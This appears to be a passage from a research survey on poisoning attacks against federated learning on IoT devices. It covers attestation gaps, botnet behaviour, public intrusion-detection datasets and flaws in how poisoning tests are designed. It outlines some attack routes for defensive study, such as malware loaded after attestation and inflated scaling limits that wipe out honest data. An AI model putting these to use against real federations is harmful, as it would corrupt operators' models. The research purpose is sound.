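A fingerprint describes the program in storage at the moment of the check, but an attacker may alter the program in working memory afterwards. XCPE got past Google's tests by downloading most of its harmful components after the device had started. A server would therefore have to check devices again during training, ideally in every round.

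Trusted hardware can reduce this gap by running the training program in a protected area that other software on the device cannot change. Everything that training keeps in memory must then fit in that area, but even Ellis's small image network needs more memory than a typical microcontroller has in total. The program that reads the sensor must also run there, since malware could otherwise pass false readings to an intact training program.

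Checks that rely on information from a device can fail if that information is false. The proxy company Oxylabs said that its software would not use a device without a signal that the owner had consented, but its supplier faked the signals. Oxylabs later promised to get better at recognising unapproved versions of apps. A federated server has the same weakness if it relies on participants' reports that their software is genuine, without hardware to verify them.

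None of these measures detects physical manipulation, such as placing a heater beside a thermometer, and a zero-knowledge proof that the resulting update is within bounds would still be valid. Because the attacker has to visit each sensor, physical manipulation is better suited to attacking a few gateways with little data than a fleet of 10,000 sensors.

| Measure | What it stops | What it does not stop |
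|---|---|---|
| Limit per internet address | Many fakes on one connection | Fakes behind residential proxies |
| Individual device keys | Fakes without a real device | Malware on genuine devices, dishonest manufacturers |
| Remote attestation | Replaced training software | Malware in approved firmware, changes after the check |
| Training in protected memory | Changes during training | False readings from outside the protected area |

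### What attackers do with the devices they control

So far, botnet operators have mainly made money from their devices in simpler ways than poisoning models. XLab found that more than 96% of Kimwolf's commands concerned relaying traffic for customers, and XCPE's customers mostly sold proxy access or faked ad views. This supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that someone with so much access has better uses for it than lowering a model's accuracy.

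The argument is weaker for attackers with other goals. In April 2026 security experts warned that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence were using old routers to steal Microsoft Office login tokens from more than 18,000 networks, without installing any malware. Such a group might well want an intrusion detector to overlook its traffic, and it could rent a suitable fleet from a botnet operator.

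Poisoning would also be harder to discover than the attacks that made these botnets known. The victim of a denial-of-service attack notices it at once, and proxy traffic reaches companies that track it. A poisoned update goes only to the federation's own server, whose operator may not notice any difference. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that poisoning is rare. It would be stronger evidence that crude poisoning is rare, because operators would notice if their model suddenly gave the same answer for every input.

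## IoT datasets: what exists and what a sound test would need

Researchers who test poisoning on IoT data mostly reuse public recordings that other teams made to train intrusion detectors. Rey and colleagues reviewed eight of these datasets and found that they were all collected at a central location. Anyone who uses one for federated learning therefore has to decide how to divide the records among participants, and this decision can change the result of a poisoning test.

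### Recordings of hijacked devices

The creators of an IoT attack dataset usually set up devices in a laboratory, record their normal traffic, then attack or infect them and record again. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) reports that N-BaIoT's creators started recording each device immediately after connecting it to the test network and later infected the devices with the botnet programs Mirai and Bashlite. Two of the nine devices, a doorbell and a webcam, have no Mirai data.

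Larger datasets often include emulated devices, which are programs on an ordinary computer that imitate a device. *About MedBIoT data set* (Guerra Manzanares, Medina Galindo and colleagues, 2020) describes running actual malware on a network of 83 real and emulated devices. The devices are fans, locks, light bulbs and switches, and the recordings cover the early stages of a botnet, when it infects devices and spreads. In *CICIoT2023*, both the attackers and the victims are real devices.

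In some datasets, the hostile and normal traffic come from different hardware. In Stratosphere IPS's *Aposemat IoT-23*, each malware sample ran on a Raspberry Pi, while the normal traffic came from other devices. A detector could score well by recognising the Raspberry Pi instead of the malware. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection in Realistic IoT Networks* (2026) notes that other teams have simulated attacks with ordinary computers, which carries a similar risk.

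Two datasets from 2025 were designed with federated learning in mind. In *Gotham Dataset 2025*, Belarbi, Spyridopoulos and colleagues (2025) emulated 78 devices in a smart city and recorded each one separately at its connection to the gateway. In *A crowdsensing intrusion detection dataset for decentralized federated learning models*, Feng, Huertas Celdran and colleagues (2025) ran eight malware programs on eight Raspberry Pi spectrum sensors and stored each sensor's data in its own folder.

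Two other releases from 2025 offer more kinds of data. *DataSense* combines sensor readings with network traffic recorded at the same time in an industrial test network. York University's *New Dataset Alert! (BCCC-IoT-IDS-Zwave-2025)* describes a smart home with more than 110 devices, many using the Z-Wave radio standard.

| Dataset | Devices | Contents | Hostile data |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT (2018) | 9 real | Traffic statistics | Mirai and Bashlite on the devices |
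| Bot-IoT (2018) | Simulated | Network traffic | Simulated scanning, flooding and data theft |
| TON_IoT (2019) | Real and emulated | Traffic, sensor readings, system logs | Simulated attacks, including ransomware |
| MedBIoT (2020) | 83 real or emulated | Network traffic | Mirai, Bashlite and Torii |
| IoT-23 (2020) | A Raspberry Pi and three other devices | Network traffic | 20 captures of malware |
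| Spectrum sensors (2022) | 4 real | 75 kinds of internal event | Eight falsifying versions of the sensor software |
| Edge-IIoTset (2022) | 13 real sensors | Network traffic | 14 simulated attacks |
| CICIoT2023 (2023) | 105 real | Network traffic | 33 attacks |
| Gotham (2025) | 78 emulated | Network traffic | Mirai and scripted attacks |
| Crowdsensing (2025) | 8 real | Internal events and traffic | Eight open-source malware programs |
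| DataSense (2025) | Industrial sensors, cameras, smart plugs | Sensor readings and traffic | 50 attacks |
| Z-Wave (2025) | Over 110 | Traffic, messages, device activity logs | 88 attack scenarios |

### Assigning records to participants

Rey and colleagues looked for a realistic way to divide each of their eight datasets among participants, meaning one that keeps the natural differences between them:

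| Possible split | Datasets |
|---|---|
| By device, with the files already separate | N-BaIoT |
| By internet address | MedBIoT |
| By internet address or by scenario | Bot-IoT, TON_IoT, a set of attack traces from 27 devices |
| None found | IoT-23, Kitsune (mainly security cameras), a set with two home devices |

A split by scenario treats each recording session as a participant. A camera recorded in three sessions counts as three participants, so this split is better suited to testing different network conditions than to testing compromised devices.

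For Edge-IIoTset and CICIoT2023, which are newer than this review, a researcher can divide the original network captures by address. Versions prepared for machine learning may no longer allow this. When Guerra-Manzanares and Huang (2026) compared four datasets in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*, they removed all addresses so that their models could not learn them. This is sensible for training a detector. In a poisoning test, the experimenter still needs each device's identity to assign the records, but can keep it in a separate column, which the model should never receive.

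### Sensor readings and federated benchmarks

An operator who wants to predict motor failures or electricity demand needs sensor readings instead of network traffic. Several public datasets contain them:

- **Activity recognition.** In the UCI HAR dataset, 30 volunteers carried a phone at the waist while walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Each volunteer can serve as one participant.
- **Smart meters.** The Low Carbon London trial recorded the electricity use of 5,567 households every half hour between 2011 and 2014.
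- **Air quality.** A dataset from Beijing has hourly measurements from 12 stations over four years, so it covers several winters and summers.
- **Machines.** Martone, D’Ambrosio and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor-Based Monitoring Data from an Industrial System of Centrifugal Pumps*, published data from wireless sensors on three pumps at an Italian research centre. MIMII, which the creators of DataSense list in their survey, has sounds of normal and faulty machines. In the bearing data from Case Western Reserve University, engineers damaged the bearings on purpose.

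These datasets are closer to the work many sensors do, but most contain no attacks. An exception in the same survey is SWaT, from a small water treatment plant built for research, where experimenters altered sensor values in transit through the plant's network. However, the plant is a single site, and dividing its sensors among participants would leave each participant measuring a different physical quantity.

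Federated benchmarks combine such data with a standard training procedure. FedAIoT, which Alam, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers eight datasets from IoT devices, including smartwatches and home sensors. It also tests training with wrong labels and with less precise numbers. The wrong labels imitate honest mistakes, so the results suggest how well a model tolerates bad data. An attacker, however, would choose which labels to change.

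### Participants that are too similar

The simplest way to divide a dataset is to shuffle the records and deal them out equally, which gives each participant a similar mix of traffic. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things* (Mármol Campos, Fernández Saura and colleagues, 2021) instead divided the TON_IoT dataset by internet address, using the ten addresses that received the most traffic as participants. The share of normal traffic then ranged from 0.7% to 100% across participants.

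Splitting the records among participants at random can make a defence look better than it is. Of the 4.4 million records, 38.5% are normal, and a random split would give every participant close to that share, typically within 0.1 percentage points. A participant that swapped all its labels would have about 61.5% labelled normal, and any comparison of updates would probably expose it. In the split by address, even an honest participant can have only normal traffic, so the attacker is much harder to recognise.

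Giving every participant the same number of records of each type makes training easier. Mármol Campos and colleagues used Fed+, an aggregation method that lets participants keep somewhat different models. With one address per participant, accuracy hardly changed over 300 rounds. With balanced records, it rose for about 50 rounds and then stayed between roughly 80% and 100%.

Equal sample counts also hide how much distinct data each device has. Rey and colleagues gave each device 100,000 samples for the classifier, so that every device has the same influence on the model. With 95% normal traffic, the thermostat needed 95,000 normal samples but had only 13,113, so each appears about seven times on average.

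IoT devices produce very different amounts of data. In the Gotham dataset, six of the 78 devices account for 77% of the packets, and all six send or receive video. If each packet counts as a sample, FedAvg gives one museum camera a weight of 19% and the city power sensor 0.04%. An attacker who compromised only that camera would control 1.3% of the devices but 19% of the average. A test that gives every participant the same amount of data cannot show this difference.

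### Test data that repeat the training data

Each N-BaIoT sample describes one packet with 115 numbers that summarise recent traffic over periods ranging from a tenth of a second to a minute. For two packets a tenth of a second apart, the one-minute periods overlap by 59.9 seconds, so many of their numbers are almost the same. If an experimenter randomly assigns 80% of packets to training and 20% to testing, there is a 96% chance ($1 - 0.2^2$) that at least one of the two packets next to a test packet is in the training set. A model can then score well by memorising its training data.

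Rey and colleagues avoided this by splitting each recording by time. They trained on the first 79%, left out the next 1% and tested on the last 20%. In UCI HAR, whose samples overlap by half, the test data instead come from volunteers who were absent from the training data.

The crowdsensing dataset may have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues monitored eight devices for a combined 288 hours and summarised the data in 30-second windows. That should yield 34,560 non-overlapping windows, but they report 342,106, about ten times as many. If the windows overlap, a random split would put nearly identical records in both the training and test sets.

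Repeated data also distort backdoor tests. If the poisoned training samples and the test samples come from the same malware recording, a high success rate may only show that the model has memorized that recording. A better test would take its test samples from a separate infection, ideally on a different device.

Scaling the data before release can also hide a way to attack. Feng and colleagues scaled each measurement to between 0 and 1 using its smallest and largest values across all devices. In a real federation nobody has all the data, so participants must agree on these limits. In the system Rey and colleagues describe, participants report their own smallest and largest values to the server. If real packets are at most 1,500 bytes and one hostile participant reports a maximum of 1.5 million, every honest packet size shrinks to 0.001 or less, and the model can barely use it. Researchers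 can test this attack only with unscaled data, which Feng and colleagues also provide.

### Tasks that are too easy

Guerra-Manzanares and Huang cite detectors with accuracies of 99.87% and 99.91%. Such figures can mean very little on Bot-IoT because only about 9,500 of its 73 million records are normal, so a detector that flags everything would be 99.99% accurate on the full dataset. The 99.87% result is more meaningful because it comes from balanced data.

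Even with balanced data, an easy task can hide the harm done by both an attack and a defence. If hostile and normal traffic are very different, a few wrong labels hardly move the boundary between them. A rule that discards half of the honest participants may also barely reduce accuracy, because each remaining participant has enough data to learn the task. In Rey and colleagues' experiments, one participant could train an excellent classifier alone.

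The same detectors often fail elsewhere. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang trained models on one of four datasets and tested them on the other three. Accuracy was mostly around 90% on the dataset used for training and around 50% on the others, where the models flagged a great deal of normal traffic. (The paper describes its test data both as balanced and as keeping each dataset's original proportions, so it is unclear whether 50% is as bad as guessing.)

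*BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) makes a related criticism of the original N-BaIoT detector, which trains a separate model for each device. The detector is almost perfect on devices it has trained on but cannot handle unfamiliar types. Rey and colleagues' classifier did work on an unfamiliar device, but that device came from the same laboratory as the training devices and carried the same malware.

Testing across datasets makes the task harder and exposes some of these weaknesses. But according to *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), this testing cannot fully replace tests on real gateways with limited resources and mixed traffic.

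### Attack traffic is not an attack on training

The 33 attacks in CICIoT2023 target devices and networks, for example by flooding a camera with traffic. None is an attempt to corrupt a federated model. A participant that trains on this traffic with the correct labels is honest, and its updates help the detector.

The experimenter has to add the poisoning, for example by swapping labels or changing updates, so the number of attacks in a dataset does not measure how thoroughly it can test defences against poisoning. An experimenter can use malware traffic as the poison, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they hid it among a weather station's normal packets, but still has to decide how much to inject and when.

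The spectrum-sensor data come closer, because the malicious software falsifies radio measurements. But Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues recorded the sensors' internal events, not the measurements. Researchers would need the measurements to test how falsifying them damages a model of the radio spectrum.

### How many devices a test needs

An attacker must control at least one participant, so with $N$ participants the smallest compromised share above zero is $1/N$.

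| Data | Participants | Smallest compromised share |
|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT with one device held out | 8 | 12.5% |
| Beijing air quality | 12 | 8.3% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 13 | 7.7% |
| UCI HAR | 30 | 3.3% |
| Gotham | 78 | 1.3% |
| MedBIoT | 83 | 1.2% |
| CICIoT2023 | 105 | 0.95% |
| Needed for 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Low Carbon London | 5,567 | 0.018% |
| Needed for 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. None of the intrusion detection datasets in the table has enough devices to test either share. The London meter dataset is large enough to test 0.1%, which is five or six households, but not 0.01%, which is less than one.

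A test needs at least one compromised participant, but with only one, the result may depend on which participant it is. An experimenter can repeat the test with a different attacker each time or use ten attackers at once. For ten attackers to make up 0.1% of participants, the test needs 10,000 participants; for 0.01%, it needs 100,000. Tests with rare attackers also need many training rounds. If the server selects 50 of 10,000 participants per round, it selects a given participant once every 200 rounds on average, so selecting that participant ten times takes about 2,000 rounds.

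Researchers often create more participants by dividing one device's data. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because their samples are independent and devices of the same type behave alike. Feng and colleagues ran tests with up to 32 participants using data from only eight devices.

Splitting a dataset among many participants leaves each with little data. Divided evenly among 10,000 participants, N-BaIoT's normal traffic would give each about 56 samples. If each of the nine devices' traffic were instead split among 1,111 participants, those with the thermostat's traffic would get about 12 each.

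Splitting one doorbell's data among several simulated clients produces clients that differ only by chance, whereas real doorbells hang on different houses and have different visitors. Honest updates from the simulated clients would be too similar, so a poisoned update would stand out. This setup can test how often the server selects an attacker, but it is a poor test of whether a defence can recognise one.

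A better approach is to record several devices of each model, measure how much they differ and simulate the rest of the fleet with the same variation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the measured spread from $k$ devices has a typical relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(k-1)}}.$$

This is 50% for three devices, the number of Raspberry Pi 4 sensors in the spectrum data, and 16% for 20 devices.

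A random sample needs more devices to capture unusual surroundings. If 1% of a fleet's sensors are in cold stores, a random sample of 20 sensors has an 82% chance of missing them all. With 200 sensors the chance is 13%, and it takes 299 to bring it below 5%. An experimenter who knows about the cold stores can choose a few sensors there, but a random sample may be the only way to find conditions that nobody expected.

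### What a suitable dataset would contain

Every record should identify its source device, product model and firmware version. Botnets often infect many units of a few models, so a realistic test would compromise all devices that share a flaw instead of choosing devices at random. The DataSense documentation already lists each device's name, role, type, and hardware and network addresses. The spectrum-sensor data include five days of normal operation under each of two software versions, so they can be used to measure how much an update changes normal behaviour.

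The records also need timestamps over a long period, because data from honest devices drift as seasons change and machines wear out. Gotham has only two hours of normal traffic. *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* (2026) places different families of attacks from a medical-device dataset in successive periods, which imitates the arrival of new threats but not gradual change in the honest devices. A year of recordings would show whether defences that track each participant's history, such as SecureDyn-FL, wrongly reject honest sensors when their readings change in winter.

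Natural faults and attacks need separate labels. Bandaru and colleagues label their bridge data with terms such as "drift" and "outlier", which describe what the readings look like. For poisoning research, the label should also give the cause, since an ageing thermometer and one beside a heater can produce the same curve. Researchers could then measure how many faulty but honest sensors a defence excludes, and how much useful data it loses with them.

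Logs of battery charge, connections and missed deadlines would show which honest sensors drop out together. Chen and colleagues model a device's computing resources and its connection as independent. Suppose half of the honest sensors have enough power to finish training and half have a good enough connection to deliver an update. If the two are independent, a quarter of the honest sensors deliver an update, but if the same sensors have both, half do. An attacker who controls 10% of the selected participants, all of which answer in time, would supply 31% of the updates in the first case and 18% in the second.

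The dataset should preserve the number of samples each device naturally produces and state how many each device can store. A microcontroller may produce thousands of readings a day but have room for only 700, and the choice of which to keep affects how long poisoned readings remain in its training data.

Some readings should come from physically manipulated sensors, such as a heated thermometer, a covered camera or a loosened vibration sensor. *False Data Injection Attack Dataset for Industrial Internet of Things* (Habib and Hasan) covers the related case of an attacker who inserts false data. A physical attack is hard to reproduce in software because it may affect several measurements at once. At the Paris airport, the humidity fell as the temperature rose. A program that only added five degrees would leave the humidity unchanged, and a defence could detect the mismatch.

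Each device type needs its own clean test set, because an average across all types would hide an attack on one make of pump. With 100 independent test recordings, a measured accuracy of 95% typically varies by about 2 percentage points through chance, compared with about 0.7 points with 1,000 recordings. The experimenter must also check that the devices are free of malware, even if they are new.

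### What to simulate, what to record and what privacy prevents

Experimenters do not need to record false updates or swapped labels. They can compute these from honest data, and a real attacker could send exactly the same numbers. They can also simulate the server's random selection and the limits of a known radio link. Most of the other items depend on how real devices behave:

| Item | Simulate or record | Obstacle to publication |
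|---|---|---|
| Device and firmware identity | Record | Helps attackers find vulnerable devices |
| Timestamps and drift | Record, since simulation only covers known kinds of drift | Shows when people are at home |
| Natural faults | Record, with some added in a laboratory | Reveals problems at a plant |
| Availability and battery logs | Record some devices, then simulate more | Shows how often someone triggers a motion sensor |
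| Sample counts | Simulate from real counts | Can show how busy a household or machine is |
| Physically manipulated readings | Record | Little, in a laboratory |
| Clean test sets | Record on checked devices | Same as for the training data |

Removing names and addresses from a dataset is not enough to protect people's privacy. *CERTIoT-6G* (2026) reports earlier findings that traffic patterns alone can identify a device's type and manufacturer. Mármol Campos and colleagues warn that an attacker could infer people's daily habits from the traffic of their wearables and other devices.

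The usual ways of protecting privacy remove information that a poisoning test needs. Rounding times to the nearest day would hide when a family comes home, but it would also hide which sensors go offline together. Merging rare device types into a larger group would make households harder to identify, but would also hide the devices whose honest updates a robust aggregation rule is most likely to discard.

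Collecting data in a laboratory avoids most of these problems because the experimenters own the devices and nobody lives there. The experimenters can manipulate readings, create artificial faults and produce clean test sets. But laboratory data cannot show how thousands of sensors behave in homes and factories over several years, and the owners of those sensors may have chosen federated learning to avoid sharing their data.

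Instead of recordings, operators could publish statistics, such as how much devices of the same model differ, how often they drop out together and how many samples they hold. Computed over hundreds of devices, these statistics would reveal little about any one household, although a factory might still object. Researchers could use them to simulate fleets with realistic differences between devices, but they would still need real recordings to check whether the simulated updates resemble those from honest devices.
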